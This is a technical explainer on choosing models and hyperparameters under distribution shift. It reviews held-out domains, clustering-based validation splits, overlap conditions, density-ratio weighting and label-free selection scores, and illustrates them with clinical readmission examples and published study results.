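Zaveri ran the most careful test so far of whether holding out domains improves the choice of hyperparameters. A rule for choosing hyperparameters can overfit a benchmark if its designer tunes and evaluates it on the same benchmark. To avoid this, Zaveri developed a rule on some data sets and tested it on others.

A preliminary study used pictures in four styles and product reviews in four categories. It compared plain validation with a score that weighted the average and the lowest accuracy over left-out domains equally. When an optimiser searched for the best score, using the new score instead of plain validation lowered target accuracy by 0.121 points on the pictures (95% interval for the change −1.025 to +0.828) and 0.344 points on the reviews (−0.651 to −0.045). The new score also required three times as many training runs per candidate.

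The main study applied every selection rule to the same 64 configurations, which varied two learning-rate settings, weight decay, dropout, label smoothing and a momentum setting. Zaveri first evaluated all 64 on each of eight target domains from two image benchmarks, VLCS and Office-Home. The table gives the rank correlation between each of three source scores and target performance, where 1 means perfect agreement. It also gives each score's mean regret over the eight targets, measured against the best of the 64.

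| Source score | Rank correlation, VLCS | Rank correlation, Office-Home | Mean regret (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain validation | 0.806 | 0.941 | 0.943 |
| Leave-one-out mean | 0.668 | 0.980 | 2.063 |
| Leave-one-out mean minus standard deviation | 0.524 | 0.969 | 1.161 |

Plain validation had the lowest regret, and its regret was small compared with the spread of the candidates. The best configuration beat the median one by 2.8 to 9.5 points, depending on the target. On Office-Home, the leave-one-out scores ranked all 64 configurations better than plain validation did. But a high correlation over the whole pool can come mostly from recognising the bad configurations, and it doesn't guarantee a good choice among the top few.

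Zaveri used these results to design a two-step rule. It keeps the 16 configurations with the best plain validation scores, then picks the one with the highest leave-one-out mean minus the standard deviation across left-out domains. Subtracting the standard deviation penalises configurations that work well in some domains and badly in others. In the three-group example, again assuming unchanged error rates, A's accuracies of 0.90, 0.80 and 0.50 would give it a score of 0.733 − 0.170 = 0.563, while B would score 0.773 − 0.057 = 0.716.

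The rule was frozen before any training on the two test benchmarks, TerraIncognita (four camera locations) and SVIRO (images of the rear seats of ten car models). Each of the 14 domains served once as the target, and Zaveri trained each chosen configuration five times with different random seeds.

| Benchmark | Mean gain over plain validation (points) | Wins | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| TerraIncognita | +0.444 | 2 | 2 |
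| SVIRO | −0.251 | 3 | 7 |
| Both, equally weighted | +0.097 | 5 | 9 |

The 95% interval for the combined gain runs from −0.685 to +0.960, so the study found no reliable improvement. Results for individual targets varied much more, from a gain of 2.7 points at one camera location to a loss of 4.3 points on one car model. In all 14 cases, the rule chose a configuration with a better leave-one-out score than the one chosen by plain validation, but only five of those choices did better on the target.

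Random variation in training explains some of this disagreement. The same configuration's accuracy typically had a standard deviation across seeds of 2.3 points on TerraIncognita and 1.2 on SVIRO. For 11 of the 14 targets, the rule beat plain validation with some seeds and lost with others. Two of its nine losses were on car models where it won four of the five runs but lost the fifth by enough to fall behind on average.

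Zaveri then compared nine variants of the rule on all four benchmarks. None met the standard for further testing, and the largest average gain was 0.086 points. When Zaveri picked the variant that did best on three benchmarks and scored it on the fourth, the average result was 0.425 points worse than plain validation.

Zaveri cautions that these results do not show the two approaches are equivalent or that holding out domains fails in general. The main study used only images, one pretrained network and short training runs of 200 updates, with most of the network's layers fixed. There may also have been little to gain. If plain validation's regret on the test benchmarks was close to the 0.943 points seen in development, even a perfect rule would have gained only about one point, roughly the upper end of the interval.

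### Making the validation set as different as possible

Holding out domains requires a record of each example's domain, and the recorded domain may not be what matters. A hospital's name, for example, is only a rough guide to how its laboratory stains tissue. Napoli and White proposed basing the split on differences in the data itself. They make the validation set as unlike the training set as possible, so that the selected model has to perform well under a large shift.

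The idea comes from distributionally robust optimisation, which minimises the worst error over a range of possible distributions instead of the error on one. Here the range is the set of ways to split the source data into training and validation sets, and the goal is to find the model with the lowest error on the hardest split. Searching for that split directly would take a lot of computation. Napoli and White instead use a known bound, in which a model's validation error is at most the sum of its training error, the mismatch between the two sets, and a term that is small if a single model can do well on both. They therefore look for the split with the greatest mismatch.

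They measure mismatch by the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). A kernel, a function that measures how similar two examples are, implicitly represents each example as a point in a space of features. The MMD is the distance between the average point of the training set and the average point of the validation set. For n examples divided into n_T for training and n_V for validation,

total spread = spread within training set + spread within validation set + (n_T · n_V / n) · MMD²,

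where spread means the sum of squared distances from the average. The total is the same for every split, and the user fixes the sizes of the two sets. Making the MMD as large as possible is therefore the same as making the spread within the sets as small as possible, which is what k-means clustering does with two clusters.

For example, four patients aged 30, 40, 70 and 80 have a total spread of 1,700. If the two younger patients are in one set and the two older in the other, the spread within the sets is 100 and the average ages differ by 40 years, which gives 100 + 1 × 40² = 1,700. If 30 is paired with 70 and 40 with 80, the spread within the sets is 1,600 and the averages differ by only 10 years.

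Napoli and White train a network on all the labelled source data and cluster the examples by the network's internal features. The algorithm alternates between computing the average of each of the two clusters and reassigning examples to the nearer average. A linear program makes the reassignment so that the validation set takes the same fraction of every class, since otherwise the clusters might just separate the classes. The algorithm always stops, but the split it finds may be only locally the best.

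They tested the split on six data sets of images and sound recordings, training 5,160 models. The last column shows how much of the gap between a random split and target labels each method closed, averaged over the data sets, with its standard error.

| Validation set | Average target accuracy (%) | Share of gap closed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 74.7 | 0 ± 12 |
| Random, with examples blended together | 75.2 | 10 ± 9 |
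| One domain left out | 75.6 | 28 ± 12 |
| Clustering, Gaussian kernel | 77.0 | 47 ± 8 |
| Clustering, linear kernel | 77.7 | 55 ± 6 |
| Target labels | 80.1 | 100 ± 5 |

Clustering closed about half of the gap, although Napoli and White note that its lead over leaving out one domain is within the margin of error. They also checked whether the gain came from the changed training data. When they used target labels to choose among the models, training on the clustered splits gave 80.2% and 80.4%, almost the same as the 80.1% for random splits, so the gain in the table seems to come from better selection.

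This result is more favourable to validation on unfamiliar data than Zaveri's, but the two studies addressed different questions. Napoli and White picked data sets and training methods for which validating on random splits did much worse than validating on target labels, because otherwise no selection method could show an improvement. Their results show what clustering can do when plain validation fails, but not how often it fails. Each search also covered only ten settings on a small network.

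Napoli and White's evidence that a greater mismatch leads to a better choice is suggestive at most. Across five ways of splitting the data, a higher MMD went with higher target accuracy on five of the six data sets, but with only five points per data set, the correlation was statistically significant on just one. The method also has less freedom in how it splits the data when there are many classes, because it must divide each class in the same proportion. In a test on whale recordings with artificial classes, they put the limit at around 100 classes.

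### Preparing for a known or an unknown shift

Matching makes the validation set resemble one particular target, while clustering makes it differ from the training data in whatever way the source allows. Suppose the patients in the three-group example differ mainly in age, and we hold out 200 of them without balancing the classes. Clustering would hold out the 100 old patients and 100 of the middle-aged ones. With the error rates given earlier, A has an error of 0.35 on this set and B has an error of 0.26, so we choose B.

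B is the right choice for the clinic for retired people. But if the new clinic served students, with 90% young patients and 10% middle-aged, A would have an error of 0.110 and B 0.166. Clustering would still hold out the same patients and lead to B, because the split doesn't depend on the target. A matched set would contain mostly young patients and lead to A. If nobody knew which clinic would open, B would be the more cautious choice, since its worst error in any age group is 0.30 and A's is 0.50.

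| Approach | Assumption about the coming shift | A case where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Plain source validation | It will not change which candidate is best | Many more old patients, on whom A does badly |
| Leaving out whole groups | The target differs from the source groups about as much as they differ from each other | A clinic unlike any of the existing ones |
| Clustering | It may be large, and follows differences already present in the source | A shift towards patients the source already covers well |
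| Matching or weighting | The target inputs are known, and the label depends on them in the same way | An unrecorded trait that affects the label |

The assumption behind plain validation is easiest to defend when the model is correctly specified and data are plentiful, or when one candidate is clearly better everywhere. Clustering needs the least information about the target, but it doesn't guarantee a good choice for the source population, so Napoli and White prefer a random split when no shift is expected. They also advise using unlabelled target data if it is available when the data are split, and point to another of their algorithms that can choose a validation set closer to the target.

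## How much the two populations must overlap

The approaches described so far differ most when part of the target has no counterpart in the source. Suppose that every old patient in the city clinics is under 85, but 200 of the 500 old patients at the new clinic are over 85. Matching with a caliper leaves these 200 out, and so does weighting, because there are no source patients over 85 to weight. Both methods then pick the candidate that does best on the other 800 patients. Predicted labels cover all 1,000, but the labelling model has to extrapolate from younger patients to those over 85. Source validation ignores the target's ages and relies on the city's ranking of the candidates holding at the new clinic.

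### Two possible worlds

Suppose settings A and B keep their earlier error rates on everyone under 85. These patients contribute 0.2 × (−0.06) + 0.3 × (−0.02) + 0.3 × 0.20 = 0.042 to A's target error minus B's, so B is ahead. Now suppose A and B make different yes-or-no predictions for 100 of the patients over 85. For each of these 100, exactly one setting is right. If A is right about all of them, the difference becomes 0.042 − 0.100 = −0.058 and A is the better choice. If B is right about all of them, B leads by 0.142.

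The available data, including the source labels and target inputs, are the same in both worlds. Covariate shift holds in both, because each world has a single labelling rule that applies to both populations. A selection rule without target labels must therefore make the same choice in both worlds, and that choice is wrong in one of them. Choosing at random doesn't help, because the rule would have the same chance of picking B in both worlds.

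The same calculation shows how much overlap can be missing before the choice becomes uncertain. If A and B disagreed on only 40 of the patients over 85, B would be ahead by at least 0.002 whatever those patients' labels were. In general, the candidate that leads on the covered patients is the better choice if its lead is larger than the share of target patients who are uncovered and on whom the candidates disagree. We can estimate both quantities without target labels. Even when the ranking is uncertain, one choice may risk more regret than the other. Here, choosing B risks a regret of 0.058, while choosing A risks 0.142.

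Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, prove more generally that, without restrictions on the classifier, the data determine its target accuracy only if they determine the labelling rule on the target. Choosing between two candidates requires less, because only the sign of the difference in their target accuracy matters.

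*Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath, 2019) gives an example in which the inputs are points in a square. The source fills the upper-left and lower-right quarters, the target fills the other two, and the label is positive in the upper half. One candidate predicts "positive" in the upper half and another does so in the left half. Both are perfect on the source, but on the target the first is always right and the second is always wrong. Each coordinate taken alone has the same distribution in both populations, so a balance check on single traits would find perfect balance even though the populations have no inputs in common.

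### What the hardness theorems add

Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, studied three assumptions: similar input distributions, a classifier in the chosen family that does well on both populations, and covariate shift. They proved that if either of the first two is missing, covariate shift is not enough to guarantee success for any algorithm that lacks target labels. They also constructed pairs of tasks that look identical in the available data, where reweighting the source data greatly improves learning in one task and badly damages it in the other.

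Other results show that overlap alone is not enough either. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) includes a theorem about algorithms that must choose from a fixed set of predictors, as hyperparameter selection does. Without target inputs, such an algorithm can fail however many labelled source examples it has, even if no input is more than twice as common in the target as in the source, because it can't tell which part of the source the target resembles. This counts against plain source validation, but matching and weighting do use target inputs.

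Target inputs help only if there are enough of them. According to *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David and Urner, 2012), the total number of examples needed can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows, even under strong assumptions about how the populations are related. When possible inputs far outnumber the examples, few inputs appear in both samples, so an overlap between the populations may not be visible in the data. Most of the extra examples can be unlabelled target inputs, which are usually easy to collect.

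One objection to these theorems is that they concern worst cases. Dong, Liu and Mao (2025), in *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, instead give each possible world a probability and average over them. They still find a limit on how well any learner can do, which depends on how uncertain the target labels remain given all the data. Even infinite samples would reveal the labelling rule only where the source has examples. But if doctors know that readmission risk rises steadily with age, some worlds become much less likely than others. In the example, B is the better choice unless the world that favours A has a probability above 71%. Predicting labels relies on this kind of knowledge, usually an assumption that the labelling rule is smooth.

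Some newer methods remain stable when the populations don't overlap, but they don't supply the missing information. Yamamoto and Wainwright (2026), in *TILT*, propose a training method whose implicit weights on target examples are always between 0 and 1. If the source and target densities are weighted equally, a young target patient gets a weight of 0.75, a middle-aged one 0.50, and an old one under 85 much less. A patient over 85 gets a weight of zero because the source has no patients that old, so the method stays stable by ignoring errors on those patients.

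### How overlap fades as features are added

Overlap can disappear through many small differences as well as through a complete gap. Suppose each of d independent features has a standard normal distribution in the source, and its mean is 0.3 standard deviations higher in the target. The density ratio for one feature is exp(0.3x − 0.045), and the average of its square over the source is exp(0.09). The ratios multiply because the features are independent, so the effective sample size is exp(−0.09d) times the actual one. The best possible source-or-target classifier has an AUC of Φ(0.3√d/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

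| Features | Effective share of source sample | Ideal classifier's AUC | Target examples with a density ratio above 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 0.58 | 0% |
| 10 | 41% | 0.75 | 11% |
| 50 | 1.1% | 0.93 | 62% |
| 100 | 0.01% | 0.98 | 83% |

With 50 features, 1,000 source examples give an effective sample size of about 11. With 100 features, an effective sample size of 100 requires about 810,000 source examples. Matching has the same problem, because a matched set containing 20% of the source data can properly represent only target inputs whose density is at most 5 times their density in the source population.

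The two populations overlap in the formal sense, because every input has a positive density in both. But they don't satisfy *strict* overlap, which requires the propensity score to stay at least some fixed distance η from 0 and 1. *Stable Causal Estimation with Optimal Transport* (2026) explains that ordinary overlap makes the right answer identifiable in principle, but many weighting methods effectively need strict overlap to be stable.

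D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017), in *Overlap in Observational Studies with High-Dimensional Covariates*, showed that strict overlap becomes more restrictive as the number of features grows. For equally large samples, d independent features with variance 1, and propensity scores between 0.1 and 0.9, their bound on the average difference in means is about 2.7/√d standard deviations. That is 0.84 for 10 features, 0.27 for 100 and 0.08 for 1,000. A shift of 0.3 in each of 100 such features is therefore incompatible with those limits on the score, whatever shape the distributions have. Validation needs only the upper limit, but dropping the lower one raises the bound only slightly, to about 2.8/√d.

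Strongly correlated features are an exception, because they carry less separate information about the population. If every pair of the 100 normal features has a correlation of 0.5 and all of them shift upwards by 0.3, the effective share is 84%, compared with 0.01% for independent features. Such a shift would be plausible if the features were 100 measures of general frailty and the target patients were a little frailer. But if half of the features shifted upwards and half downwards, against their usual pattern, overlap would be even worse than with independent features.

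Strict overlap can also be too demanding. D'Amour and colleagues note that it fails for any two different normal distributions, even with one feature, because the density ratio has no upper limit in the tails. This hardly matters in the table's one-feature case, where almost no target example has a ratio above 5. *Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift* (Adil and Błasiok, 2025) gives a guarantee that allows a small share of the target to exceed a limit B on the ratio. The number of labelled source examples required grows with B², so doubling B quadruples it. Kpotufe and Martinet suggest that covariate shift between widely separated normal distributions may be hard for any approach in the worst case, not just for weighting.

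Researchers often respond to poor overlap by trimming, or discarding examples with extreme scores. In the example with 100 independent features, keeping only scores between 0.1 and 0.9 would discard 79% of the pooled examples. Trimming also changes the population that the estimate describes, as a caliper does when it leaves target patients unmatched. *Three Routes to One Answer* (2026) shows this with a well-known comparison between people in an American job-training programme and respondents to a general population survey, who barely resemble them. Restricting the analysis to the region of overlap changed both the population and the estimated effect.

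### Reading a source-or-target classifier

The AUC of a source-or-target classifier measures how different the populations are, not how much of the target the source covers. In the three-group example, a classifier that uses only a patient's age has an AUC of 0.76. Adding the date of the record raises the AUC to 1.00 if every target record is newer than every source record. This perfect separation is harmless if no candidate's errors depend on the date. *Text Rationalization for Robust Causal Effect Estimation* (2025) describes a similar effect in text, where irrelevant words push the estimated scores to extremes even though the populations overlap on everything that matters. The near-perfect separation in the Uber study could have come from variables that affect the candidates' errors or from irrelevant ones.

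A high AUC can also mean that the source is broader than the target. Suppose a tenth of the source patients have exactly the target's mix and the rest are of kinds that the target lacks. The ideal classifier has an AUC of 0.95, yet every target patient has plenty of counterparts if the source is large. The density ratio is 10 for every target patient, so 10,000 source patients include 1,000 suitable for validation. D'Amour and colleagues prove that if a classifier's accuracy exceeds 1 − η, the scores can't all lie between η and 1 − η, but here the scores break only the lower limit, which is harmless for validation.

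A low AUC does not guarantee overlap. If 5% of target patients are of a kind missing from the source and the rest have exactly the source's mix, even the best possible classifier has an AUC of only 0.525. Those 5% of patients could change the ranking of two candidates that are less than 5 points apart on the other patients.

Other measures of difference have the same weakness. Johansson and colleagues compared a target that the source fully covers with one that it covers only partly. The maximum mean discrepancy was smaller for the partly covered target. They proposed a measure that counts only regions where the source density is near zero and the target density is higher. It correctly gave 0 for the fully covered target and 0.33 for the partly covered one.

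Clinical researchers call such a classifier a membership model and report its AUC as a c-statistic. *Pitfalls of single-study external validation* used one to compare groups of patients who had bled from a ruptured brain aneurysm. The membership c-statistic was above 0.80 for five groups and between 0.70 and 0.80 for seven others, yet the model under study still separated high-risk from low-risk patients well in all twelve. The only group in which it did not was from Leeds, where the membership c-statistic was just 0.69. Membership c-statistics are not always comparable with AUCs from adversarial validation, because some membership models, such as the one in *Predicting prolonged work absence due to musculoskeletal disorders*, also use the outcome, which is impossible when the target is unlabelled.

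We can interpret the classifier better by starting with the target examples it scores highest. We can check which features set them apart, whether any source examples resemble them on the other features, and how often the candidates disagree on them. We can then remove a suspicious feature and retrain the classifier. If removing the date lowers the AUC from 1.00 to 0.76, we still need to determine whether the date matters.

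### Dropping features and matching on learned ones

Dropping a feature from the propensity score is safe if, among patients with the same values of the remaining features, the difference between the candidates' losses doesn't depend on the dropped feature. It is also safe if, among those patients, the feature has the same distribution in both populations. But then the feature doesn't help separate the populations, so dropping it doesn't improve overlap.

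For example, suppose a quarter of the old source patients have dementia, compared with three-quarters of the old target patients. Setting B's error is 0.20 among old patients without dementia and 0.60 among those with it, while A's is 0.50 in both groups. B's error among old patients is then 0.30 in the source, as before, but 0.50 in the target. If the propensity score includes dementia, the density ratio reaches 15 and a matched set can hold at most 6.7% of the source data. Dropping dementia brings the highest ratio back to 5, but the validation estimate of B's target error is then 0.248, while the true value is 0.348. A's target error is 0.330, so B is selected even though A is better.

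The labelled source data can reveal this problem, because B does badly on the 25 source patients with dementia. The data are less informative about a feature such as the date, because the source contains none of the target's dates, although we can check whether errors have changed over past years. *Efficient transport and generalization of survival treatment effects* (2026) found a similar trade-off in estimating treatment effects. Reweighting on a smaller set of relevant traits reduced the variance substantially, but the method depends on choosing the right set.

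Matching in a learned representation drops information less visibly and carries the same risk as weighting in one. Johansson and colleagues point out that covariate shift in the inputs is guaranteed to carry over to the features only if the network is invertible, meaning that no two inputs share the same features. Otherwise, the label distribution at given features averages over several kinds of patient, which the two populations contain in different proportions.

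In the square example, a representation that keeps only the horizontal coordinate has the same distribution in both populations and allows perfect prediction on the source, but the resulting model is wrong everywhere on the target. *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation* gives another example in which the feature distributions match and the source error is low, but the target error is high. A learned representation is safe if it keeps everything relevant to the candidates' errors, but the source labels can't confirm that for inputs found only in the target.

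### When the same inputs lead to different labels

Dropping features improves overlap but makes it harder to defend the assumption that labels depend on inputs in the same way in both populations. D'Amour and colleagues describe this tension for treatment effects, where recording more traits leaves fewer hidden differences between the groups but makes the groups easier to tell apart. A hospital that matches on age alone has good overlap but a doubtful assumption about labels. If it matched on 500 traits instead, the assumption would be more plausible but the overlap would be poor.

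No amount of input data can test that assumption. Suppose half of the source patients have a symptom, and 80% of patients with the symptom have a disease, compared with 20% of those without it. In the target, 74% have the symptom. One candidate predicts disease only for patients with the symptom, and another predicts it for everyone. If the risk at each level of the symptom is unchanged, as covariate shift requires, the first has a target error of 0.200 and the second 0.356. But the symptom may instead be more common because the disease is. If 90% of target patients have the disease and it causes the symptom as often as before, the first still has an error of 0.200, but the second has an error of 0.100. Garg and colleagues use a similar example, with normal distributions, to show that no single method can estimate the error correctly in both situations.

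Differences in care between countries can have the same effect. Suppose A and B disagree about a third of old patients, with A predicting that they will stay out of hospital and B that they will return. In the source country 80% of these patients return, so B's error among old patients is 0.20 lower than A's. The target country sends nurses to visit such patients at home, and only 30% return. B's error among old patients is now 0.133 higher than A's, and the target errors are 0.247 for A and 0.331 for B.

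A matched set of 20 young, 30 middle-aged and 50 old source patients could be perfectly balanced on every recorded trait. A would still have an error of 0.330 on this set and B an error of 0.248, so matching would select B, with a regret of 0.085. An ordinary random split would select A, which happens to be the right choice here. Better balance can't correct the mistake, because the matched patients' labels come from a different system of care.

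Differences in recording are even harder to interpret. Suppose care is the same in both countries, but the target country counts a readmission only if the patient returns to the same hospital, which misses five in eight returns. Its records would show the same fall from 80% to 30%. Labels from these records would favour A for these patients, although B better predicts who returns to hospital. The choice between A and B depends on whether the clinic wants to predict all returns to hospital or only recorded readmissions.

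Such differences are common in medicine. *External validation and calibration of risk equations* found that several equations overestimated the risk of kidney failure among people with type 2 diabetes in Taiwan, and suggests that inconsistent definitions of kidney failure may be one reason. One equation's developers had used diagnosis codes and included dialysis and transplants, while the Taiwanese study used repeated laboratory measurements of kidney function. The underlying risk may also have differed between the populations, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the definitions.

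Bertsimas, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts*, studied patients at six hospitals in the United States, Europe and Japan who had surgery for colorectal cancer that had spread to the liver. They warn that patients with the same records may have different outcomes because of standards of care or unrecorded factors, such as genetic changes in the tumour. Predicted risks were less accurate when the hospitals' patients differed more, with rank correlations of 0.61 for patients treated by surgery alone and 0.74 for those who also had chemotherapy. But the measure of difference combined inputs and outcomes, so these correlations don't show which kind of shift reduced accuracy.

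### Evidence that would settle a particular case

When the source data leave a gap in overlap, the useful evidence is about the disputed patients. In the earlier example, B leads by 0.042 on the covered patients, so A is the better choice only if it is right about more than 71 of the 100 disputed patients over 85. Knowledge of how risk changes in very old age may make that implausible. We can also train models with both settings on data that exclude the oldest source patients, then test them on those patients. If they predict well, that gives some support for extrapolating past 85, though the pattern may not continue.

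The easiest evidence to obtain about the assumption on labels is in the two countries' treatment guidelines and coding manuals. *Fairness Violations and Mitigation under Covariate Shift* (2019) similarly stresses background knowledge of plausible shifts, because testing its assumptions otherwise requires labelled target data. If the source includes several hospitals, we can match patients between them and compare the outcomes. Clear differences after matching would warn us that the assumption may also fail at the new hospital, but finding none would be reassuring only if the new hospital is of the same general kind as those in the source.

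Labelled target patients provide the most direct evidence. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) uses them to divide a fall in performance into two parts by comparing a model's losses in the two populations over the same mix of inputs, limited to inputs found in both. A difference in loss suggests that the relation between inputs and labels has changed, and the rest of the fall comes from the change in inputs. The comparison can't cover kinds of patients found in only one population.

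Labels from a third hospital are a weaker substitute. Bertsimas and colleagues argue that a model may succeed at one outside hospital only because the patients there resemble those used to build it. Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, describe how to run an external validation study, beginning with a high-quality data set.

Choosing between two candidates may take very few target labels. In the home-nursing example, suppose the gaps between A and B among young and middle-aged patients are the same in both countries. B is then the better choice if more than about 55% of the disputed old patients return to hospital. The clinic could follow 20 of these patients, chosen at random, and select B if at least 12 return. If the true return rate is 80% or 30%, the clinic would choose wrongly at most about 1% of the time.

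## Whether a better estimate of target error leads to a better choice

Good overlap makes it possible to estimate target error from source data, but choosing the best candidate only requires validation to rank it first. Underestimating every candidate's error by 0.10, for example, doesn't change their order. Even an estimate that is right on average can favour the wrong candidate in the one validation set we have.

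Suppose two candidates differ by 0.02 in target error. If a method's estimate of that gap is unbiased but has a standard deviation of 0.04, the method picks the worse candidate 31% of the time. If another method underestimates both errors by the same amount, but its estimate of the gap has a standard deviation of 0.01, it picks the worse candidate about 2% of the time, no matter how large that amount is. The unbiased method would need sixteen times as much data to pick the worse candidate as rarely.

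### When bias changes the order

Biases are seldom exactly equal. If a method's biases favour the worse candidate by b, the true gap is Δ, and the estimated gap has standard deviation s, then

P(worse candidate chosen) = Φ(−(Δ − b)/s),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With Δ = 0.02 and s = 0.01, this probability is 16% for b = 0.01 and 31% for b = 0.015, the same as for the noisy unbiased method. If b exceeds 0.02, the method usually picks the worse candidate, and more data makes the mistake more certain.

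The biases differ when the candidates have different errors on groups that the source underrepresents. In the three-group example, source validation underestimates A's target error by 0.160 and B's by 0.056. B's true target error is 0.082 lower than A's, but the biases differ by 0.104, so source validation selects A.

The next table shows the average regret, in percentage points, as the target population gets older. Middle-aged patients stay at 30% of the target while old patients replace young ones. Each method uses 100 validation patients with the age mix it produces on average. The error rates stay fixed, and the two models' mistakes are independent.

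| Old patients in target | Plain source validation | Weighted validation | Matched validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (no shift) | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 20% | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 30% | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 40% | 3.7 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 5.4 | 1.9 | 0.7 |

At 20%, the choice of method hardly matters because A and B are almost tied, so picking the wrong one adds little regret. At 50%, increasing the source validation set from 100 to 1,000 patients would raise the average regret of plain validation from 5.4 to 7.4 points. The table overstates the benefit of matching because it doesn't account for the old patients that a matched set takes from training.

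### Lucky candidates

Noise in the validation scores leads to the wrong choice more often when there are more candidates. Suppose one candidate has a target error of 0.25 and all the others have 0.30. Each validation score is an unbiased estimate of target error, with independent noise of standard deviation 0.04. With one other candidate, the better one gets the lower score 81% of the time. With 50 others, it gets the lowest score only 18% of the time, because at least one of the others usually scores lower by chance. The lowest score then averages about 0.21, although the chosen candidate's target error averages 0.29.

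A search over many settings can overfit the validation set by picking settings that scored well by chance. For this reason, Gavin Cawley and Nicola Talbot argued in 2010 that low variance in a selection score matters at least as much as lack of bias. Four times as much validation data would halve the noise and raise the better candidate's chance of being selected from 18% to 59%. Weights that cut the effective sample size to a quarter would undo that gain, and Zhang and colleagues warn that a few large density ratios can inflate the variance.

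The effect is usually milder for real candidates because their error estimates share some noise. But a long search on a small or heavily weighted validation set is still risky, and a shorter list of candidates can lead to a better choice.

### A target-like sample that usually chose correctly

A simulation in *Statistical Testing under Distributional Shifts* directly measured the choice between two models. The source inputs formed two equally common clusters, and the target contained only one. Each run trained a logistic regression and a random forest on 2,000 source examples and kept 1,000 for testing. It then resampled the 1,000 without repeats, favouring examples with high density ratios, to get a subset that resembled the target.

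Logistic regression had the higher AUC on the target. A significance test detected this in 87% of 500 runs on the target-like subset, never on the full source test set, and always on true target data. Picking the model with the higher AUC on the subset, without a significance test, would have been right at least as often as using the test on that subset.

However, the conditions were favourable. The simulation used the exact density ratio, which never exceeds 2 here because half of the source comes from the target's cluster. It also compared only two candidates, so there was little risk of overfitting to the validation set.

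### Label-free scores for domain adaptation

Ericsson, Li and Hospedales (2023), in *Better Practices for Domain Adaptation*, tested selection on much larger pools. They used six methods that adapt image classifiers to unlabelled target images, and 21 pairings of source and target. For each method and pairing, they tried ten hyperparameter settings and saved 20 versions of the model during each training run. They used each of 15 scores to choose among the saved models. One score was accuracy on source validation data. Most of the others measured the model's behaviour on target inputs, for example how certain its predictions were or how cleanly the target images formed clusters.

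The table shows six of the scores. Models chosen with target labels, the benchmark for regret, had an average accuracy of 69.87%.

| Score | Rank correlation with target accuracy | Accuracy of chosen models (%) | Regret (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-measure (clusters) | 0.65 | 66.26 | 3.61 |
| Adjusted Rand index (clusters) | 0.62 | 63.60 | 6.27 |
| Source accuracy | 0.50 | 65.55 | 4.32 |
| Entropy (certainty of predictions) | 0.30 | 62.14 | 7.73 |
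| Maximum mean discrepancy | 0.30 | 51.59 | 18.28 |
| Calinski–Harabasz index (clusters) | −0.60 | 25.91 | 43.96 |

As in Zaveri's study, a good ranking of the whole pool of models did not guarantee a good choice. The adjusted Rand index ranked the models better than source accuracy did, but the models selected with it were worse. Most of that loss came from a single adaptation method, MCD, for which the selected models had an average accuracy of 46.45% with the index and 63.83% with source accuracy. Over the other five methods, the averages were 67.03% with the index and 65.89% with source accuracy. Entropy and the maximum mean discrepancy had the same rank correlation, but their regrets differed by more than ten points.

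By contrast, in a second experiment where adaptation had no access to the source data, V-measure chose well despite a rank correlation of only 0.09. Its chosen models averaged 61.30% accuracy, close to the 64.89% possible with target labels. For one adaptation method, the adjusted Rand index chose models with an accuracy of 1.60%, although the pool included the original, unadapted model at about 56%. Even a score that usually works may therefore need a safeguard against disastrous choices.

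Ericsson and colleagues also found that the best scores worked better when computed on target images that the adaptation had not used. Adaptation can overfit the unlabelled target inputs, so a model may look better on those inputs than on new ones from the same population. The main comparison reports each score on whichever set of images gave it the best result, which slightly overstates how well the scores work. None of the 15 scores used weighting or matching.

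Deep Embedded Validation, which does use weighting, chose almost perfectly on You and colleagues' image tasks but badly on Setinek and colleagues' hot-rolling task.

Volpi, Moreo and Sebastiani (2025), in *Transductive Model Selection under Prior Probability Shift*, had more consistent success with a different kind of shift, in which the proportions of the classes change but the inputs typical of each class stay the same, as when a disease spreads without changing its symptoms. For each target batch, they chose the model with the highest predicted accuracy on that batch. Over 29 data sets, with 1,000 target batches each, the chosen models averaged 0.771 accuracy, compared with 0.745 for models chosen by ordinary validation.

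With little shift, both methods chose almost as well as someone who knew the target labels. As the shift grew, ordinary validation chose much worse models, while the new method stayed close to the best choice. The candidates included models trained with different class weights, so they differed in which class they got wrong, and a change in class proportions could easily change their ranking. The new method still did worse than ordinary validation on some data sets, such as one on phishing websites, where its accuracy was 0.743 against 0.806.

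### Choosing well before estimating well

Labeling a few target examples makes it possible to compare error estimation more directly with finding the best model. *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* compares methods for choosing which target examples to label next. One method, Active Testing, picks examples that help estimate the models' losses, then weights the results to keep the estimates unbiased. The paper's own method, CODA, picks the example whose label should most reduce uncertainty about which model is best. It starts by treating the candidate models' combined predictions as provisional labels, which introduces some bias.

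The comparison covers 26 tasks and more than 3,500 models. It adds up the regret after each of the first 100 labels, so a method does well by finding a good model early. CODA had less total regret than Active Testing on 21 tasks, and in over half of cases it found a model within one point of the best with fewer than 25 labels. Active Testing beat labelling examples at random on only 16 tasks. Weighted estimates from a handful of labels are unbiased, but they vary too much to be a reliable basis for choosing a model.

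Bias was harmless, or even useful, unless it favoured a particular kind of candidate. CODA's bias caused severe failures on a few tasks. On one language task, CODA's total regret was 6.1 times that of random labelling because it wrongly estimated how common the two classes were and came to favour a model that gave every example the same label.

### Tuning estimates of treatment effects

Model selection in causal research has a similar gap between the available data and the quantity of interest. A person either receives a treatment or doesn't, so one of the two possible outcomes is always missing. To estimate the effect for untreated people, a model must predict how they would have done with treatment, using outcomes from treated people who may differ from them. The treated group then corresponds to the source population and the untreated group to the target.

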